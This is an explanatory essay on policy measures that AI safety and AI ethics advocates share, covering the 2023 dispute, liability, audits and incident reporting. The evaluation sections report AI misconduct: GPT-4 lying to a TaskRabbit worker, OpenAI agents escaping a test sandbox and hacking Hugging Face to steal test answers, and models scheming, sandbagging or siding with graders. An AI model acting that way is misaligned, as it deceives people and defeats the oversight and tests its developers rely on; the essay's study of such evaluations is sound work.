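# What AI safety and AI ethics advocates agree on: mandatory evaluations, standards and democratic oversight

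## Two communities and the measures they argue about

AI safety and AI ethics are two overlapping communities of researchers and advocates who study the harms of artificial intelligence and want governments to regulate it. The safety community worries mainly about severe harm from highly capable systems, including their use to make weapons and the loss of human control over them, while the ethics community worries mainly about harm that AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. The two have argued publicly, most sharply in 2023, over which of these dangers deserves attention. Over the same years, both have asked for independent tests of AI models, binding rules and public bodies that can enforce them.

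### Origins and institutions

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces the safety community's roots to problems in mid-twentieth-century control theory. Many of its members come from the "rationality" community, which formed around online forums about sound reasoning, and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. Some are also longtermists, who think decisions now should give heavy weight to the interests of people in the far future. The community's central argument is that human goals are too complex to specify exactly in code. A system that acts on its own may therefore pursue something its makers did not intend, and if such systems keep improving, their makers may eventually be unable to correct or stop them.

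The AI safety community's institutions include the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit whose stated mission is research, training new researchers and advocacy for safety standards (*Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*). The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute, which by 2023 was among the most vocal groups calling for AI regulation (Fortune, 2023). Encode, a youth-led group that began as Encode Justice, usually campaigns alongside them.

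The ethics community grew out of research on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Its members trace harm to people and institutions. For example, a company trains a system on records of past decisions that reflect old prejudices, then sells it to an employer or a police force that applies those prejudices at scale. Members of this community want to hold the builder and the buyer responsible, and to ask whether anyone should have built the system at all.

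The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, takes no corporate funding and opposes commercial surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after Google forced her out as co-lead of its Ethical AI team. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) describes it as a place for research independent of large technology companies. DAIR starts from the belief that AI is not inevitable and that its harms are preventable. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, studies how automation and data-driven technology affect social life.

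Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers from the two fields. Self-improving agents, collusion between AI systems and catastrophic risk appeared almost entirely in safety papers. Algorithmic management at work, data collection without consent and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions appeared almost entirely in ethics papers. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, though with different aims. Ethics researchers mostly treat governance as a way to assign liability, while safety researchers mostly treat it as a way to keep systems robust and reliable.

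### The quarrel of 2023

The quarrel reached the newspapers in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Their stated reason was that laboratories were racing to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect other AI research or products already on the market.

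The letter also called for lasting measures that had little to do with a pause: regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of very capable systems and large computing facilities, a system of auditing and certification, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real. The signatories also wrote that decisions about whether to build nonhuman minds "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

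The letter's first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who published it as Shmitchell. The four did not welcome the citation. In the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter promoted a narrative that benefits the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have." All four published a reply on 31 March.

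In that reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected almost all of the letter's account of the danger. They called the risks it described hypothetical and longtermism a dangerous ideology. They listed exploited workers, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands as harms, and said the letter addressed none of them. They also objected to the phrase "digital minds" because describing software as an agent shifts responsibility away from the companies that make it.

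Yet Gebru and colleagues said they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, though they did not endorse the pause. They called for laws requiring companies to disclose when media is synthetic and to document their training data and model architectures. They also said builders should be accountable for what their products produce. They agreed with the letter that unelected tech leaders should not make the decisions about AI, and added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley money should not make them either. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls and workers who filter violent content.

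Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement's purpose, according to a preamble described in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), was to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the release that society also had to grapple with immediate risks such as misinformation. But the sentence proposed no measures, so unlike the March letter, it contained nothing that someone who doubted the danger could support.

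### Distraction and neglect

Critics in the ethics community argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harm and serves the companies that build AI. Legislators and funders have limited time and money, they say, so time a committee spends on rogue machines is taken from problems such as biased hiring software. Researchers have since used survey experiments to test whether the public's attention is limited in the same way. The AI Now Institute adds that talk of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, gives governments an excuse not to act while existing systems change their citizens' lives.

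The second half is about who benefits. According to Bristow and colleagues, warnings of extinction help AI companies to recruit, attract investment and shape regulation in their favour, because the warnings imply that their products are very powerful. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to make it safe. Gebru repeated the point in October 2026, saying in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* that executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic advertise their systems as all-knowing while lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing law. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to shape the rules meant to restrain it.

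That accusation fits an executive who warns of extinction and then asks to police himself better than it fits the Future of Life Institute, which had asked for new regulators and for liability. Even where the second half of the accusation is right about motives, it doesn't settle how large the danger is, because a company can profit from a true warning.

The safety community counters that catastrophic risks are neglected. If there is a real chance that AI will kill or disempower most of humanity, working on algorithmic bias alone is like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic, according to a comparison that Bristow and colleagues report. The Center for AI Safety's *About us* page calls AI safety "remarkably neglected" given its importance. Safety advocates also complain that critics ridicule them, dismissing language models as "spicy autocorrect" without considering what agents built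 on them might do. Hendrycks compared the situation to pandemic planning before COVID-19, when it received little public attention and preparation would have helped most.

This argument depends on how likely disaster is. Enormous stakes make even a modest chance important, but many in the ethics community put the chance of uncontrollable AI close to zero for the foreseeable future, and some reject the terms of the question. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, argues that the name "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. Bristow and colleagues consider the likelihood of out-of-control AI arguably the main disagreement between the communities and trace much of the ill will to it. People who find the danger absurd will look for another motive in those who warn of it, and their refusal to discuss it will seem reckless to anyone who finds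 it plausible.

### More than two camps

Commentators in 2023 often described the dispute between the two communities as a schism. Bender objected, in a post that OODA Loop excerpted, that the word is ahistorical because a schism splits something that was once whole, and the two had never been a single field. The history supports her. The communities came from different disciplines with different habits of argument, and many of their members had hardly dealt with each other before the quarrel. Safety researchers who asked people at ethics conferences outright why they dismissed rogue AI thought they were having an ordinary discussion, but their hosts felt interrogated.

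Bristow and colleagues call the picture of two opposed camps a "false binary". In a shorter conference version, *Views on AI Aren’t Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas suggest that people say so openly when they agree with the supposed other side. People disagree about whether AI could cause extinction, whether recent progress is a real leap and whether companies gain from alarm, and an answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. For example, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can build a superintelligence but still thinks the attempt can do damage. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts.

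Some subjects don't clearly belong to either community. In the Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023), the ethicist Wendell Wallach put social justice in one category, threats to human existence in another, and machines that make decisions, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, in a third.

Many of the organisations that lobby on AI belong to neither community. Trade unions took up the subject because of job losses and the monitoring of workers, consumer groups because of fraud and defective products, and child-safety groups because of what chatbots say to minors. These groups have members, money and experience of getting laws passed, and most of them took no part in the argument of 2023. Some companies oppose regulation of either kind. In *Helen Toner and Zach Arnold on a Common Agenda* (Frazier, Toner and colleagues, 2024), Zach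 Arnold, an analyst at Georgetown University, warned that this opposition might leave both communities on the margins. His colleague Helen Toner said on the same programme that "two camps" was a simplification they had adopted to make an article easier to write. It still works for describing where particular advocates started.

### What the measures are

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might give a model the same job application twice, changing only the applicant's name, and compare the scores. Arnold told Frazier and colleagues that in 2024 there were still no good answers to basic questions such as whether a model is safe, whether it is biased, and whether it will work reliably inside another system. The AI safety and AI ethics communities can both use evaluations, each to answer different questions.

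In an audit, someone other than the developer checks whether a model or a company meets stated criteria. For example, an outside firm might read a developer's records and interview its staff to find out whether the company ran the pre-release tests it had promised. Audits can include evaluations, but they also cover documents, procedures and people.

A standard specifies in writing what counts as adequate testing, documentation or risk management. For example, a standard might set how many times testers must try to break through a model's safeguards and what they must record when they succeed. Without a standard, an auditor can check a company only against its own promises.

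Democratic oversight means that elected or publicly accountable bodies control the rules, sometimes with direct participation by citizens. For example, a parliament exercises democratic oversight when it sets the legal conditions for releasing a model and can summon the regulator to explain how it enforces them. A panel that a company appoints and can dismiss does not provide this kind of oversight.

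### Doctrine and proposal

A doctrine is a community's account of which AI harms matter most, what causes them and how likely they are. A proposal names a party and what that party must do. The March 2023 letter and the reply to it each combined doctrine with proposals, which is why the overlap between their proposals was easy to miss. The letter's signatories wanted watermarks partly to track leaked models. Gebru and colleagues wanted people to know when they were looking at synthetic media, because such media reproduces oppression and pollutes public information. A law requiring watermarks could have served both purposes without legislators having to choose between the two accounts of the danger.

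Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly separate work on shared problems from attempts to merge communities or worldviews, which they think may be neither feasible nor desirable. But people's beliefs still affect how they draft a proposal. The letter's signatories asked for liability for "AI-caused harm", while Gebru and colleagues, in their reply, wanted to avoid wording that blamed the software. Two groups support the same proposal only if they would require the same party to do the same thing, and they can use the same word for different demands. By transparency, Gebru and colleagues meant disclosure of training data and model architecture, but a developer that published only its safety test results could also call that transparency.

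## The shared policy lists of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, people from both communities proposed measures that the other community could also support. The Center for AI Safety endorsed three proposals in a one-page document. Civil society groups issued a communiqué at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In August 2024, Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown University published an agenda in Lawfare, an online magazine about law and national security. All three documents include liability for developers, but most of the other measures appear in only one or two.

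### The Center for AI Safety's list

The Center for AI Safety's undated page *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* endorses measures that others had designed to address harm AI already causes. The center wrote that safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability want much the same from regulators, and that consensus would help get the proposals adopted. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a statement mainly about losing control of advanced AI, similarly argues that present and emerging risks often share mechanisms and solutions.

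The center took two of its proposals from Kak, Myers West, Hanna and colleagues (2023), *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*. The AI Now Institute helped to lead this April 2023 brief on the EU's draft AI Act. One draft of the act would have let the developer of a general-purpose model, one that customers can adapt to many tasks, avoid responsibility by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions. Kak and colleagues called this a loophole that would leave the blame with smaller firms that build products on the model but cannot inspect its training data or repair its faults. The center quoted the passage and argued that better liability law could help people harmed by misinformation or biased algorithms get redress and would give companies an incentive to make safety a priority.

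The other borrowed proposal was to regulate a model throughout the product cycle, starting with the collection of its training data. Kak and colleagues pointed out that models reproduce hate speech and memorise phone numbers and medical documents, and that a customer who adapts a model later cannot remove these faults. The center agreed that rules on training data could reduce bias, and added that they could stop companies from profiting from copyrighted work without paying for it. The center also saw safety benefits in data rules, which might help prevent goal misspecification, in which developers give a system an objective that differs from what they want. Sourcing data responsibly would also take time, "slowing the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research."

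Kak and colleagues gave no such reason. They wanted companies to be accountable for their data, and nothing in their brief suggests that they wanted to slow research down. The difference would matter to a legislator choosing between two versions of a data rule. If large developers could quickly buy licences for all the text they needed, the people who wrote it would be paid and development would not slow down. A long approval process that left the data unchanged would slow development without paying the writers.

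The center's remaining proposal, human oversight, came from the EU's draft act, under which a person must be able to override a harmful decision. According to the Center for AI Safety, human reviewers could catch biased decisions and false information, and could detect and disable a hazardous system before it did damage. In a chapter of *AI Now 2023 Landscape* (Kak and Myers West, 2023), however, the AI Now Institute described human review as typically superficial, because reviewers tend to defer to the algorithm, and warned that managers can use it to evade responsibility.

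Some safety researchers had signed the AI Now brief before the center quoted it, including Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, and several researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British institute that works largely on risks from advanced AI. Timnit Gebru was one of the brief's lead authors, weeks after she and her co-authors had rejected the pause letter's account of the danger. But the safety researchers signed as individuals, and none of the nine institutional signatories was a safety organisation.

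### The Bletchley communiqué

The UK government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to discuss frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. On 1 November 2023, twelve of the organisations and researchers attending, including the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), issued a joint statement, CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023).

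The signatories wanted governments to start by enforcing existing laws. They also asked for laws requiring independent tests of AI systems at every stage of development and deployment, for legal liability and redress, and for new powers to punish companies that break the rules. They considered voluntary commitments inadequate. They argued that governments should not wait for more research on other questions, because a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy lapses and other harms was "already sufficient to clearly justify baseline protections like mandatory transparency and testing."

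They also argued that governments need working institutions for current problems before they can handle future ones. A safety advocate could accept much of this. A regulator that can already demand access to a hiring system and fine its maker would not have to win those powers from scratch when a more dangerous model appeared. The tests carry over less well, because comparing how software scores men and women shows little about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

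Most of the signatories came from the ethics community, including the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. The exception was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) also lists the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI as confirmed attendees, but none of them signed. They may have disagreed with the text, or nobody may have asked them to sign.

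Seven weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute had sent the British government its *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), which included mandatory independent audits, national agencies with enforcement powers, changes to liability law and a global database of AI incidents. It even suggested a session on harm from simple algorithms, with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example. On these points the institute was close to the communiqué.

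The two groups, however, wanted testers to look for different things. The institute wanted auditors to check whether potentially dangerous models had dangerous capabilities and whether people could control them, and wanted governments to prohibit the release of any model that failed. The CDT communiqué called for evaluators to study systems where people use them, such as workplaces and border posts, and to ask whether AI was the right tool for the job. The institute also asked for licences for large training runs and limits on the open release of powerful models. Neither request appears in the center's list, the communiqué or Arnold and Toner's agenda.

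### Arnold and Toner's agenda

Arnold and Toner (2024) wrote *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* for advocates of AI regulation, who were losing. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills but passed almost none, and technology lobbyists had overtaken the advocates after a slow start. Arnold and Toner thought the feud between the two communities, which they called "doomers" and "ethicists", was helping the lobbyists. They proposed six measures that each community could support for its own reasons, and warned that none would be easy to achieve.

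The first shared proposal was to build public-sector expertise. Arnold and Toner described federal agencies as short of money and of staff who understood AI, and proposed higher public salaries, proper funding and faster federal hiring. The safety community argued that a government without experts cannot tell when a model has become dangerous, which is why the Future of Life Institute wanted officials to have early access to models for testing. Expertise mattered to the ethics community because it makes regulators less dependent on the companies they regulate. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was still making this argument in September 2026, when she called for a structure that "doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job."

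They also wanted the government to spend more on measurement science, which develops reliable ways to test AI. In 2024 most risk assessments came from the developers themselves and relied on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Because red teams improvise, nobody can repeat their work exactly or use it to compare two models, and marketers can pick the most flattering results. Safety advocates need better measures because a rule that stops a release at some level of danger can't work if nobody can measure that level. Ethics researchers need them because averages hide unequal treatment. As Kak and colleagues noted, a facial recognition system can score well overall and still do much worse on women and racial minorities. But they also warned legislators against writing any narrow benchmark into law, since developers could then treat meeting it as a box-ticking exercise.

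Arnold and Toner's most detailed proposals concerned third-party auditing. They proposed that federal agencies require certification from an independent auditor for at least some of the AI systems they bought. They also proposed an AI equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that oversees the firms auditing listed companies. It would inspect AI auditors, who might otherwise be too lenient with the companies that pay them. Two years earlier, in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the ethics researchers Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) had similarly recommended evaluating algorithmic auditors and perhaps accrediting them. The safety case for audits is that they can find dangerous capabilities that a developer has missed or has a motive to play down, while the ethics case is that they give outsiders a way to hold developers and users to account. In *Outsider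 Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues argue that AI policy has neglected what other fields know about making such outside scrutiny work.

Arnold and Toner modeled their proposal for incident tracking on aviation and cybersecurity. Volunteers were already compiling reports of AI failures from public sources, but Arnold and Toner wanted a permanent public system with government funding and the power to investigate. Safety researchers hope to learn from small failures before large ones happen. In *AI incident reporting*, a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane counts more than 10,000 incidents reported in the news since 2014 and argues that a reporting system would quickly show how AI goes wrong. The ethics community can use a public record to show who is being hurt now and to support demands for a remedy. CSET, Arnold and Toner's institute at Georgetown, had already proposed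 combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary and citizen reports. Citizen reports matter most for harms that the company responsible may never notice, such as an unfair benefits decision.

Under their disclosure proposal, companies whose systems affect people's rights or safety would have to reveal information such as their training data, internal test results and risk management practices. Disclosure would give governments early warning of safety risks, since developers know far more about their newest models than governments do. It would also address an ethics concern, because nobody can trace a discriminatory result to its source without knowing what went into the model. These two purposes call for different readers, since a company could warn a government office in confidence, but that would not help a rejected job applicant find out why the software marked her down.

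Finally, Arnold and Toner asked for a clear allocation of liability. They argued that no one has a strong incentive to make a technology safe if no one is accountable when it fails. Safety advocates value liability chiefly for this incentive, and the Future of Life Institute expected it to discourage corporate leaders from taking excessive risks. The ethics community also wants compensation for people already harmed, and wants to stop large developers from passing responsibility to their customers. The practical step was to begin a process to define liability. Arnold and Toner pointed to cybersecurity, where the White House had recently endorsed a similar principle after decades of delay.

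### What the lists have in common

The table shows which measures each document contains.

| Measure | Center for AI Safety | CDT communiqué | Arnold and Toner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent testing or auditing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure or transparency | Training data only | Yes | Yes |
| Regulation across the product cycle | Yes | Testing only | No |
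| Human oversight of automated systems | Yes | No | No |
| Public-sector capacity | No | Enforcement powers only | Yes |
| Measurement science | No | No | Yes |
| Incident tracking | No | No | Yes |

Federal certification is the proposal closest to a binding requirement. An agency would have to refuse an uncertified system, and a company that wanted the contract would have to hire an auditor. But Arnold and Toner did not specify which systems the rule would cover or what an auditor should check. The AI Now brief also makes a specific demand, that developers should not escape responsibility through a disclaimer. A legislator could meet it by deleting one exception from a draft.

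The call for an audit overseer specifies the institution but not its work. Financial auditors apply existing accounting rules, whereas AI auditors in 2023 had no agreed methods or definition of harm. In its chapter on audits, the AI Now Institute asked what auditors were auditing for and which harms counted. Where the law leaves these questions open, companies and the auditors they hire can answer them to suit the companies. AI Now preferred that regulators inspect for breaches of a defined rule, as the Australian competition authority did with the travel website Trivago's algorithms. It also feared that audits would displace deeper reforms. Seven months later it signed the CDT communiqué's call for independent testing, but that text required independence from industry and let regulators and researchers set the terms of access. AI Now's support for testing therefore doesn't extend to every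 audit a safety organisation might propose.

"Human oversight" and "transparency" are easier to agree on because each can mean very different things. "Human oversight" covers both an employee who approves a hundred automated decisions an hour and an engineer with the authority to shut down a model. Both groups support government spending on expertise and measurement for a different reason, which is that it places no duty on companies and doesn't require the government to take a position on what the danger is. Officials would still have to decide which tests to fund first.

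Incident reporting requirements can become narrow once legislators fill in the details. California, New York and Illinois now require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which the three states define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Mackenzie Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

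In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to their test. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report it. Even a mandatory report needs little more than a date and a short summary, far less than the investigations that Zachary Arnold and Toner had wanted. The definition is even less useful to the ethics community, because a system that wrongly denied benefits to thousands of families would fit none of the four categories.

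### Which measures became law

Other items have partly become law. The same three states require large developers to publish frameworks, which DLA Piper (2026) describes as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. These meet some of the demand for disclosure. Illinois also became the first state to make large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but lawmakers have since delayed a core part of the act.

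Liability, the one demand in all three documents, has a more complicated record. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes as extending strict liability to stand-alone software. Under strict liability, a victim must show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive covers AI systems and lets victims claim for personal injury, damage to property and damage to data, according to EU Reporter's *New liability rules for victims to seek compensation*. Discrimination is not on that list, so the directive helps someone injured by a faulty robot more than someone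 rejected by biased hiring software.

Members of the European Parliament argued over the gap in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members wanted a new AI liability act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Such a law might apply to an accident like the Hugging Face breach, which happened before release. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, replied that the AI Act was enough.

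In the United States, politicians of both parties support liability in principle. A bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A draft from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Neither proposal settles who should pay when a company's software discriminates.

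The Trump administration also favours liability, but as a substitute for regulation. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told her that existing law may be too weak for this, and few precedents establish whether the developer or the user is responsible for what an agent does. Arnold and Toner wanted liability alongside audits, disclosure and incident tracking. Those measures would also help victims prove their cases, because without them someone suing a developer would have to get most of the evidence from that developer.

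## Independent evaluation and audit of AI models

Independent evaluations and audits can provide evidence about a model that does not come from its developer, and the two communities have done more practical work on them than on any other measure they share. In 2023, Jonas Schuett, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to judge 50 proposed practices, and 51 replied. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* reports that 98% of respondents agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should have third parties audit their models. The same share supported tests for dangerous capabilities. But the sample was small, the researchers chose whom to invite, and respondents who support audits may disagree about what auditors should look for.

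### Bias audits and capability tests

In the ethics community, auditing began with outsiders testing commercial products. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians through three programs that classified faces as male or female, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru did not need the companies' cooperation, because they used the same interfaces as any customer.

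Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three companies. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4% for the same group. The difference suggests that the publicity pushed the named companies to improve. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and her colleagues later concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable, and that much depends on the institutions around the audits.

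The safety community's tests started inside the companies, on unreleased models. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to a team that later became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The team tested whether GPT-4 could acquire money and computing power and copy itself to new servers. It could not, although in one exercise it got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment. The team could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and it never tested the version OpenAI released.

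Bias auditors usually measure how often a product already on sale goes wrong across many ordinary cases. Capability testers look for the worst a model can do, preferably before release. The US standards agency NIST has tried to combine several kinds of testing. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for tasks such as planning meals. NIST tested the models directly, had red teams attack them, and studied how people used them.

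### What an auditor does and what each kind of access permits

An audit starts with a claim, such as a company's statement that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, or a rule, such as a law against discrimination in hiring. The auditor and the company then agree on what she may examine, for how long, and what she may publish. Her conclusions will depend heavily on what the company lets her see. She chooses and runs tests, compares the results with what the company has reported, and questions staff about any discrepancies. The company usually sees a draft so it can correct errors and ask her to remove secrets.

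The simplest form of access lets an auditor send prompts to the model through an API and read the answers. This is enough for many bias audits, for red-teaming and for tests of a model's abilities. But when a model fails a task, the auditor cannot be sure whether it lacks the ability or was prompted badly. When it passes every task, the auditor learns only that the tests were too easy to find its limits. METR (2026) had this second problem when it ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its capabilities from the tests alone.

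An auditor with access to a model's internals can examine its weights (the numbers set during training) and the activity inside the model as it produces an answer. The auditor can train the model further on a dangerous task to better estimate what someone who stole the weights could do with it, and can look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. An auditor concerned with discrimination could alter the model's internal representation of an applicant's sex and see whether the applicant's score changes. However, companies rarely hand over weights, because anyone who copies them has the product.

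Release checklists, incident records and interviews with staff can show an auditor how a company makes its decisions, including whether it followed its own safety procedure and whether staff knew that a product treated women worse and sold it anyway. Records of computing use can reveal undisclosed training runs. The auditor could not learn any of this by querying the model or inspecting its weights.

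Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, wants outsiders to examine the training process. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Apollo expects a model might begin to scheme, meaning to pursue its own goals covertly, partway through training and then hide the tendency before the final version. Apollo therefore asks for intermediate versions of the model, its training data, and a record of how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo has tested intermediate versions of one model that OpenAI developed without safety training. In one scenario, an earlier version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a late version did so 87% of the time.

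### Two tests with the same access

The same access can serve both communities, though the tests they run with it differ a great deal in size. Suppose two testers can send prompts to a general-purpose model and see nothing else. One wants to know whether the model, when it screens job applications, recommends men and women for interview at the same rate. If the true rates are 50% and 55%, the number of applications she needs in each group is:

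n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance that she reports a gap when there is none. The 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as wide would take about four times as many applications.

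The other tester wants to show that the model almost never gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. If it fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance that she sees no failure in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, she must make that chance smaller than 5% when p equals 1 in 10,000:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

All 30,000 attempts must pass. If one fails, she needs about 47,000 attempts in total to make the same claim. The bias test used 3,120 applications. The same number of attempts at the nerve agent question, with no failures, would show only that failures are rarer than about 1 in 1,000.

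The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble those the model will receive in use. Thirty thousand rewordings of one question are not independent, and an attacker searches for a prompt that works rather than picking prompts at random. The result is therefore better evidence about accidents than about attacks. The bias test has a similar weakness, since invented applications may not resemble the ones an employer receives. A law that gives qualified testers access to a model could help both testers, while a law that prescribes 1,560 applications per group would help only the bias tester.

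### Legal protection for outside testers

Much independent evaluation depends on people who have no contract with the developer and who risk being suspended or sued for their work. Most AI companies' terms of service forbid users to break a model's safeguards, even to report a weakness. The film artist Reid Southen, for instance, lost access to the image generator Midjourney after he showed that it reproduced frames from well-known films. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Southen, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and others asked companies for two protections for researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. They cited a report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X for fear that Elon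 Musk would sue them.

An open letter making the same requests was published in March 2024 with more than 100 signatories. They included Raji, Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist who works on measuring language models, and Julia Angwin, a journalist known for investigating algorithms. People could sign without saying which harm mattered most. Testers risked losing their accounts whether they were checking if a model would produce racist output or if it would help with a cyberattack.

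The two communities cooperated more visibly on the sequel, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues. Its 34 authors included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI; Rumman Chowdhury, who had led a team on algorithmic ethics at Twitter; and Alondra Nelson, who had overseen the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The paper argued that people who find flaws in AI models often have nowhere to report them, whereas software companies have run programmes for such reports for decades.

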